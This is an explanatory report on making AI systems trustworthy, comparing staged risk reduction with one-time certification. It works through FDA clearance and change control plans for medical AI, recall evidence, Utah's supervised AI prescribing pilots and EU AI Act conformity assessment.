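# Making AI Systems Trustworthy: Staged Risk Reduction or One-Time Certification

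## What staged risk reduction and one-time certification mean

The trustworthiness of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which it deserves reliance for a stated use. This differs from trust, because people may rely on a system that does not deserve it or avoid one that does. Developers and regulators have two broad ways of making a system trustworthy. Staged risk reduction lowers risk through successive measures and decisions during training, testing, limited use, wide use and updates. Each step goes ahead only if the expected benefit justifies the remaining risk. One-time certification relies on a single decision, before sale or release, that the system meets stated requirements. Most regimes use some of both.

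### Basic terms

The parents of a teenager learning to drive may reasonably rely on her for a trip to the shops in daylight but not for a motorway at night, so her trustworthiness depends on the use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s voluntary framework for managing AI risk, similarly describes trustworthiness as a spectrum. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. These qualities can conflict, and NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them, just as a driver who controls the car perfectly but never looks for cyclists does not deserve much reliance.

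Risk combines the probability of a harmful event with the severity of its consequences. The simplest version multiplies the two:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose the learner has a 1 in 50 chance each month of a scrape that costs £500, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that does £1 million of harm. Each risk has an expected cost of £10 a month. Few parents would see them as equal, and regulators in some industries cap the probability of the worst outcomes separately.

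Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. Lessons, seat belts and a second brake pedal for the instructor lower both of the learner's figures, but not to zero. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) notes that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people, which gives a provider reason to document it.

Assurance is evidence and argument that give justified confidence in a claim about a system. The instructor's log of lessons is a modest form of it. A gate is a point where development or release may continue only if stated conditions are met. The driving test is a gate for anyone who wants to drive alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The learner's safety case might be that she can drive alone in town by day because she has driven there for forty hours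 with an instructor, who had to brake for her twice in the first ten hours and not since. An examiner could test that argument by asking whether any of those hours were in the rain.

Other industries have long used safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them for particular risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the method suits a technology that changes so fast. A safety case cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and it may create a false sense of safety where the hazards are numerous or hard to model.

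### The stages of a system's life

Both approaches have to place their decisions somewhere in the life of a system. Eight stages cover most of it.

| Stage | What happens | A decision that can serve as a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer settles the purpose, the users and the data | Whether to build the system at all |
| Training | The model learns from data and acquires its abilities | Whether to start, continue or stop |
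| Testing | Developers and outsiders measure abilities, faults and safeguards | Whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff work with the system | Who may use it, and for what |
| Limited release | Selected users get access, or the public gets a restricted version | Whether to widen access |
| General release | The system is open to the public or the whole market | Whether to keep it available |
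| Update | The developer changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards | Whether the earlier evidence still holds |
| Withdrawal | The developer restricts, recalls or retires the system | Whether anything may replace it |

Official schemes divide an AI system's life cycle into different phases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists seven, from planning and design to the evaluation of real-world performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses three: design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring. It warns that standards bodies drew up these life cycles for systems with fairly distinct phases, whereas the behaviour of AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, is hard to predict from testing before deployment alone.

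A regime that checks systems at the point of sale has particular trouble with two stages, internal use before release and updates after it. Developers often use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about external releases. People may already have been exposed to a product's risks for months before it reaches a certifier. Updates are a problem because a provider can alter a model it hosts without notifying the companies that build on it.

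NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places checks throughout an AI system's life. An organisation first decides whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Later it determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether work should proceed. It shows before deployment that the residual risk is within its tolerance, and it keeps a way to switch the system off. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, subject to any law or industry rule.

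### The case for certification

At its best, a certificate rests on a clear rule. The developer knows beforehand what it must show, an independent examiner checks, and the product is not released until the examiner approves it. Certificates also help buyers who could never test an AI model themselves, such as hospitals and schools. They can rely on the certificate, much as a car-hire firm can check a teenager's licence instead of sitting beside her for forty hours as she drives.

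The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, received similar arguments when it asked the public about AI accountability. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which say "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful." The groups reject relying on companies' good will, auditing products already on the market, and leaving overstretched agencies or injured users to prove harm. Under their proposal, a company could not release a product while the evidence about its harms was unclear.

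Approval regulation, under which nobody may develop or sell a product until a regulator agrees, is the most demanding version. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favours a scheme, modelled on US regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power, in which developers make a safety case before development begins. This would protect people from the dangers of training and internal use as well as those of release. However, developers would have to make the case when they have the least evidence, because they cannot test a model that does not yet exist.

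The NTIA considers certification of every AI system impractical because AI will be used in so many products. It sees more promise in a voluntary certificate, which could help buyers choose and reward trustworthy sellers, provided the examiners are rigorous and independent. Several commenters feared that compulsory licences would protect large companies from new competitors. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, warned that a developer that needs permission for each version may have to wait to correct a fault in a product already in use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that audits before deployment are not enough because they may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. The NTIA agrees that responsibility for proving claims should last throughout a system's life.

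### The case for staging

The parents of a newly licensed driver may let her drive only by day for the first month, then with friends in the car, and only after that at night. They learn things from her driving that they couldn't learn from the test, and a mistake on a quiet street at noon is likely to be small.

A further reason in the case of AI is that the system being tested does not stay the same. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that AI testing should be treated as risk reduction, not verification. Conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so a passed test shows how it behaves under the tested conditions, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs. A provider may also update the model without notice, so a system that passes today may fail tomorrow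 even though its owner has changed nothing. In the guide's example, a travel assistant is instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update it sometimes ignores that instruction, no error appears, and the company notices only after customers have been unhappy for weeks.

Badagi and colleagues conclude that evaluation cannot be a release gate that a company runs only once. They recommend testing at least daily and flagging any decline of more than 5% over seven days. They still keep gates, holding a new model version out of service until it matches the old baseline. The mechanism they describe is solid, but how much harm continuous testing prevents is much less certain. Their paper is an engineering guide and does not compare outcomes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management remains limited.

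In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because it expects AI to improve continuously, with lessons from each system applying to the next. Where the risk is too high for general release, the company proposes testing the AI in controlled settings, limiting access to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

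Starting with a small release limits how many people a flaw can harm before it is found. If a flaw harms one user in a thousand, a trial with 2,000 people will harm about two of them, while an immediate release to 100 million would harm about 100,000. This helps only if somebody notices those two cases and acts on them, and a flaw that harms one user in a million would probably not show up in a trial that small.

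Medicine has had this debate for longer. In *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) contrast a "single gated licensing decision" with repeated cycles of learning, confirming and relicensing. Under their scheme, a regulator approves a drug early for a small group of patients, often people with no good alternative, and widens or narrows the approval as results arrive. Eichler and colleagues predict that patients will suffer less harm in total, even though the first approval rests on less evidence. Some organisations that assess health technologies saw the plan as an unjustified departure from tried and tested routes.

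### Weighing risk against benefit

Neither approach can demand zero risk, so each needs a rule for how much is acceptable. British law uses the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for staff of Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owners of a mine or factory weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. They may leave out a safeguard only if they can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

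This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Let C be the cost of a safeguard and B the value of the harm it would prevent. Ordinary analysis recommends the safeguard only if B is greater than C. ALARP requires it unless C is grossly greater than B, which one can write as

C / B > d, where d is larger than 1

If £300 of extra night lessons would cut the learner's expected harm by £200, an accountant would decline them, but ALARP would probably require them because a ratio of 1.5 is hardly a gross disproportion. HSE gives no general formula for d, though it accepts a greater disproportion where the initial risk is larger. In its deliberately extreme examples, £1 million is too much to spend to spare five employees bruised knees, but plainly not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Inspectors usually skip this calculation and compare an employer's precautions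 with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have recognised good practice, they weigh risk against sacrifice.

Some regulators also set fixed upper and lower limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In 2025, HSE announced a review of its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001. It said it did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

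A benefit-risk determination is a judgement about whether the expected benefits of a use, taken as a whole, outweigh its residual risks. NIST recommends making this judgement before anyone commissions or deploys an AI system. The result can differ from that of an ALARP assessment. A teenager who drives her grandmother to hospital in a car with a worn tyre may do more good than harm, but ALARP still requires a new tyre if one costs £60. Conversely, a product may have every practicable safeguard and still carry risks that outweigh its benefits.

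Eichler and colleagues insist that under any licensing system, staged or not, a drug's expected benefits should outweigh its expected risks for the patients concerned, and that anything else is unethical. Staging instead changes how much uncertainty about those estimates the regulator must resolve before the first patients receive the drug.

For the most capable AI models, the estimates themselves are weak. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, because it works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. Developers more often rely on capability thresholds, which means they require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, such as skill at cyberattack. Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster, but the result gives little information about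 that probability.

### How many decisions, who makes them, and whether they can be undone

Approval and staging are easy to combine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually, if the dangers grow, wait for a regulator's consent. OpenAI favors learning from deployment, but it also told the NTIA that it supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from treating three separate questions as one.

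The most visible difference is the number of decisions. A regime may require one decision or a dozen, and a certificate that expires after a fixed term turns one decision into a series.

The number of decisions does not determine who makes them. A company can stage a release entirely on its own judgement, or a regulator can require its approval at every stage. An intermediate arrangement, recommended in NIST's *Audience* (2023), is to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify it, which a company can do without any outsider. Whoever decides also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the company in March 2025 because he thought its account of safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Adding stages would not resolve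 his concern, because a company could apply the same lenient default at each one.

Reversibility matters most for the argument that early harm can be kept small. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access within hours. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot recall them. Even when a release can be reversed, the harm it caused may be permanent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, raises this objection in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. MIRI argues that if there is a decent chance that such a system would cause human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it without that result. People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it. OpenAI accepts that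 some models may carry risks too great for their benefits and says that it would probably test these in secure settings, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone would recognise such a model in time.

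## How the United States clears and updates medical AI

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for reading X-rays or diagnosing disease usually needs permission from the FDA, which regulates such software as a medical device. This permission is close to a one-time certificate, because the FDA decides before sale and the device can then stay on the market indefinitely. Two newer arrangements add stages. Since 2022, federal law has let the FDA authorise certain future updates together with the original product. In October 2026, Utah began a trial of an AI that prescribes acne treatments, with doctors checking fewer of its decisions over time.

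### Three routes to market

A company might make software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue. If a similar product is already on sale, the company can apply for 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must show that its software is "substantially equivalent" to the older product, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. The technology may differ, but the differences must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the evidence must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

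Without a predicate, the company has to take one of two harder routes.

| Route | Devices it suits | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence, often from laboratory tests and stored patient data |
| De Novo | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the rules the FDA sets for that kind of device; often includes clinical data |
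| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk, such as many implants that keep patients alive | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies |

A device that enters through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones. LumineticsCore, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a specialist to interpret them, took this route in 2018. Its maker had to justify a new kind of product, and competitors can now compare their software with it.

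IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries in the FDA's public list of AI devices as of 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the total a year earlier as 1,451 and reports that none of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA asked in an August 2026 discussion paper how it should assess and monitor devices that do.

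Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k), as Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. People who call for an FDA-style agency for AI models tend to have something like premarket approval in mind, but medical AI itself rarely goes through premarket approval. A 510(k) application does not require prospective testing, in which researchers follow new patients as doctors use the device. The maker of the X-ray tool can test it on stored scans instead. This is a sensible way to measure how often the tool recognises a collapsed lung, since stored scans are much like new ones, but it cannot show whether radiologists will start to skim the scans that the software leaves at the bottom of the queue.

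### How the FDA weighs benefits against risks

Under FDA rules, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. Reviewers weigh the two without a single formula. They consider how large the benefits are, how many patients will get them and how long they last, as well as how severe and frequent the harms are. For a diagnostic device, the harms include the consequences of false alarms and missed cases. Reviewers also consider what other treatments or tests patients have and how uncertain the evidence is. If patients have no good alternative, the FDA may accept more uncertainty and ask the maker to collect more data after the device goes on sale.

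Suppose hospitals run the X-ray tool on 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. The tool flags 94 of those and also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 scans, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. It may still be worth using, because 94 patients in danger get attention sooner and a radiologist reads every scan anyway. However, 495 scans move up the queue unnecessarily, and the six urgent scans it misses may wait longer than they would without the tool.

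Now suppose the company wants to sell the same software to clinics with no radiologist, where a scan without a flag counts as normal. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the clinics may send six people home with a collapsed lung. The benefits could still be larger if nobody would otherwise read the scans. The FDA therefore has to weigh benefits against risks for a stated use, and a favourable decision for one use does not carry over to another.

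In a 510(k) review, the FDA makes most of this judgement by comparing the new device with its predicate. If the predicate's benefits outweighed its risks and the new device performs as well, the new device's benefits should outweigh its risks too. This avoids much repeated work, but a weakness in the evidence for the first device can pass to its successors, and small differences can add up when each new product uses a recent one as its predicate.

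### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

A company can improve its software far more often than the FDA can review it. The ordinary rule, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, is that a maker generally needs a new submission when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness. (European law has a similar concept, substantial modification.)

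Makers can avoid this rule with a predetermined change control plan. They describe future changes in the original application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024 and a new version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, makers can use these plans under all three routes to market. The Federal Register notice (2024) lists a plan's three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact.

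The description of modifications must be specific enough for a reviewer to judge. "Improve accuracy" would be too vague. Suppose the FDA has cleared the X-ray tool for two brands of scanner, A and B, and the company expects hospitals to buy a third, brand C. The company could write that it will retrain the software on brand C images so the tool works on all three. It would also state whether every hospital will receive the update or only those that own the new scanner.

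In the modification protocol, the company describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The company commits to this procedure and a pass mark before it knows the results. For brand C, it might promise to test each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. It could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of collapsed lungs the tool finds) to be above 90%. If the new version fails, hospitals keep the old one.

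The size of the test matters as much as the pass mark. If the retrained tool finds 376 of 400 collapsed lungs, its measured sensitivity is 94% and the confidence interval starts at about 91%, so it passes. If it finds 47 of 50, its measured sensitivity is still 94%, but the interval starts at about 84%, so it fails. A plan that considered only measured sensitivity would pass the tool in both cases.

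The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. For example, retraining on brand C could make the software worse on brand A, particularly if the new images outnumber the old. The company would guard against this by repeating the full test on all three brands. It would also have to consider whether a second planned change, such as a lower threshold for raising an alarm, would interact badly with the first.

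The following table shows how the rules would apply to various updates to this tool.

| Update | Does the company need a new submission? |
|---|---|
| Retrain for brand C and pass every test in the plan | No |
| Retrain for brand C and miss the pass mark | It cannot release the update under the plan |
| Retrain for brand D, which the plan does not mention | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is likely |
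| Fix a spelling mistake on the settings screen | No, with or without a plan |
| Detect lung tumours as well as collapsed lungs | Yes, because this is a new intended use |
| Lower the pass mark from 90% to 85% | Generally yes, because this changes the plan itself |

The FDA still makes a single decision under such a plan, but the decision covers a set of future versions as well as the current one. Before releasing each update, the company must check it against conditions it can no longer choose to suit the result. This is better than requiring a new application for every version or letting the company update at its own discretion. However, the FDA does not see each test result before release, so it relies heavily on the company's honesty and on records that inspectors can examine afterwards.

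A change plan also covers only changes the maker intends. The tool's accuracy may fall even if its code stays the same, because a hospital may start treating older patients or a technician may alter the scanner's settings. To catch this, somebody has to keep measuring how the tool performs in use.

### What recalls reveal about clearance

The share of devices that need correction soon after clearance is one measure of how well clearance predicts safety. Lee and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those authorised. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and delayed or lost functions caused another 44. The FDA counts some corrections, such as software patches, as recalls, so many of these products probably stayed in use.

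Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Yet 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year. Both figures can hold because a few devices account for many of the recalls. Lee and colleagues also counted a recall once for each device it covered, so a fault in software shared by four products could count four times. The result suggests that when review misses a serious fault in an AI device, users often discover it early, in ordinary use.

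The study's most important finding is that devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning testing on data from patients, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This estimate is adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If companies recalled 4% of validated devices, it would imply recalls of about 10% of the others.

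Lee and colleagues conclude that the FDA could reduce the risk by requiring prospective evaluation, or by issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Their figures support some validation over none, but they do not show that prospective trials work better than tests on stored data. Devices tested on stored data averaged 1.9 recalls each and those tested in prospective trials averaged 2.0, compared with 3.4 for devices with no reported validation.

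The link also does not prove that missing validation causes recalls. The researchers relied on the FDA's public summaries, and a company may have done tests that the summary omits. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too quickly. Or the companies may sell to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

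Ren and Caiani (2026) later reached a similar result in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They examined 903 devices and found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. Their sample probably overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so this is more a check on the method than new evidence. They also estimated that devices that people had used incorrectly had 3.3 times the recall hazard, though the plausible range, from 0.97 to 10.71, includes no effect. If that link is real, testing software on stored scans would miss part of the problem, because it would not detect user errors such as a hurried nurse selecting the wrong setting.

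Recalls are a poor measure of whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. The search may have missed some trials, for instance if a device changed its name. But even if ten times as many devices had been studied for such outcomes, about 98% of those the FDA cleared would not have been.

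The other devices may still be useful. A tool that measures tumour volume faster than a radiologist can may be worth having even if it does not help anyone live longer. But a hospital cannot infer from clearance alone that a device will improve its patients' health. A clean recall record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a recall happens only after somebody notices a fault.

### Stricter entry or better monitoring

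Critics say the FDA checks too little after clearance. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that their devices may have caused. This works tolerably well when a pump stops or a battery catches fire. But when software misses a small fracture, the radiologist may miss it too, and nobody reports the software because the patient's later pain looks like the result of ordinary human error. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before sale often perform worse in varied real-world settings, where such errors would go unrecorded. Faults that are discovered can also take years to resolve. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when the research ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

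One answer is to require more evidence before a tool is sold. The usual objection is that trials take time, and patients lose the benefit of a good tool while they wait. Both positions are reasonable, and a small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on.

Suppose a new tool, if it works, will catch 50 emergencies a year that doctors would have missed. If it has a hidden flaw, it will instead cause 200 missed emergencies a year. A one-year trial would reveal the flaw. Without the trial, hospitals would discover it after a year of use. Let p be the probability that the tool is flawed. The trial prevents 200p missed emergencies on average, and the delay costs 50(1 − p). The trial is worthwhile if

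200p > 50(1 − p), which means p > 1/5

With good monitoring, hospitals might find the flaw in three months, after 50 missed emergencies, and the trial would be worthwhile only if p were above 1/2. With poor monitoring, they might take four years, and the trial would be worthwhile at any p above 1/17, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but weaker monitoring generally strengthens the case for strict entry requirements. People who want the FDA to admit tools quickly therefore have good reason to support more spending on monitoring. The present system combines fairly easy entry with thin monitoring.

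Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who led the recall study, said regulators should "either require proper human studies up front or give approvals that expire" unless evidence shows that the tools work, in remarks reported by Optometry Times (2025). Under an expiring approval, patients would get the tool early and the maker would have a deadline for showing that it works. But by then hospitals may depend on a product whose evidence is still incomplete, and a regulator may hesitate to withdraw it. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared* adds that makers currently have little financial incentive to run demanding trials, which are also hard to organise across many hospitals.

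### Utah's supervised prescriptions

States, not the FDA, license people to practise medicine, so an AI that writes prescriptions also raises questions of state law. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily adjust how a state rule applies to a particular AI product. The agency that regulates the field must consent, as the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In October 2026 the state added three medical pilots, which cover initial prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

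Nolla Health, a start-up, runs the acne pilot. Its app asks adults with mild to moderate acne about their medical history and scans their faces from five angles. It can then prescribe a cream or other topical treatment, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and leaves all other state and federal law in force. It states that it is not an endorsement, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

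ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes a post in which Nolla describes its stages. In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients and lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients over at least eight more weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move on from a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

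Accounts differ on whether the 500 patients include the first 100. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told the broadcaster KSL that they are the next 500 or so (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). He also said the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

Utah had already used a similar design for Doctronic, a company whose AI has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. According to Healthesystems, physicians check renewals for the first 250 patients beforehand and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then check 5–10% each month. If n cases in a stage pass without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The table gives this limit for each stage, along with the chance of seeing no serious reactions even if the treatment caused one in every 1,000 patients.

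| Stage | Patients | Highest error rate compatible with a clean record | Chance of seeing no serious reaction if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 | 3% | 90% |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| Doctronic, approval beforehand | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

A hundred error-free prescriptions could therefore come from a system that makes a mistake with one patient in 34. Five hundred would lower this upper limit on the error rate to about one in 167. These limits hold only if later patients resemble the early ones, the company does not change the model, and the physicians catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the limits double. A physician who looks at the same photographs as the AI could easily miss the same thing.

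Nolla's condition is looser than a clean record, since 95% agreement allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases. An AI whose true agreement rate with physicians was only 92% would still meet it about 18% of the time. How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. Two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same patient without either being wrong, but prescribing a cream to someone allergic to an ingredient in it could cause harm. A single agreement percentage doesn't distinguish between the two.

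A hundred cases could still justify the move to review afterwards, because the possible harm at that point is modest. If the AI chooses badly, a physician should notice within about a week, and most bad reactions to acne creams clear up once the patient stops using them. But four weeks is too short to learn much about the benefits, because many of these treatments take six weeks or longer to work.

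The move to sampling needs stronger evidence because nine in ten prescriptions will then get no routine check by a physician. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. With 200 prescriptions and two mistakes, the chance falls to 19%. Nolla's patients also complete weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time, which should reveal many problems without any sampling. The company and the state can test this while physicians are still reviewing every case, by counting the mistakes physicians find and how many of them the check-ins and messages would have revealed anyway. A small sample would be reasonable if that share were nine in ten, but if it were two in ten, the state should keep the full review, however high the rate of agreement.

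Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices. He told KSL that the company submits monthly reports on the number of patients and their outcomes. This is again the argument that delay harms patients, but acne is a weak test of it because few people come to serious harm while waiting for a cream. Utah's doctors were less receptive to the renewals pilot, which includes drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of objection. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

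The state declined to suspend that pilot. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that officials found Doctronic to be "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. That is a fair defence of the current phase but much weaker support for later ones, since a system can be safe because a doctor stops its mistakes. Boyd said the office included members of the licensing board in planning the Nolla pilot.

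Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts accept that AI may prescribe but want it to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors. Doctors qualify through examinations and then years of supervised practice, which cover far more than one condition. Nolla's narrow range makes its small number of supervised cases easier to defend, but the company is already exploring birth control. Some contraceptive pills raise the risk of blood clots, especially in smokers over 35, and a clean record with acne creams would provide almost no evidence of how well the AI identifies those patients. The count of supervised cases should therefore restart from zero for each new class of drug.

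## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Conformity assessment, as *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it, is the process of showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The company that makes the system will usually decide for itself whether the system may go on sale, whereas in the United States the FDA makes that decision for medical AI devices. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats AI much like other products. Once the assessment is complete, the company signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, before sale. The assessment resembles one-time certification, but the Act also imposes duties that last as long as the system is in use. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

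### Which systems are high-risk

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and does not require a conformity assessment for most AI systems. Only high-risk systems need one, and they fall into two groups.

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including biometrics, education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example. The provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, is exempt from the high-risk rules if the system does only a minor task, such as reformatting applications. To use this exemption, the provider must record why it applies and register the system. Systems that profile people do not qualify.

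Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI is high-risk if the product's own law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) consider this test a mistake. They work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers. They point out that most of these laws classify products by hazards that existed before the products contained AI. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even where a wrong diagnosis could kill, so the high-risk rules don't cover the AI inside them.

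The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed this group. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moves machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedure. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

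### Requirements and standards

A high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Most of these requirements are broad. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

Harmonised standards are meant to set out the Act's requirements in detail. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to work out and defend its own way of complying.

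The Commission requested harmonised standards for the Act in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, exists so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Following the standard helps a company show that it is well organised, but creates no presumption that its AI is accurate or fair.

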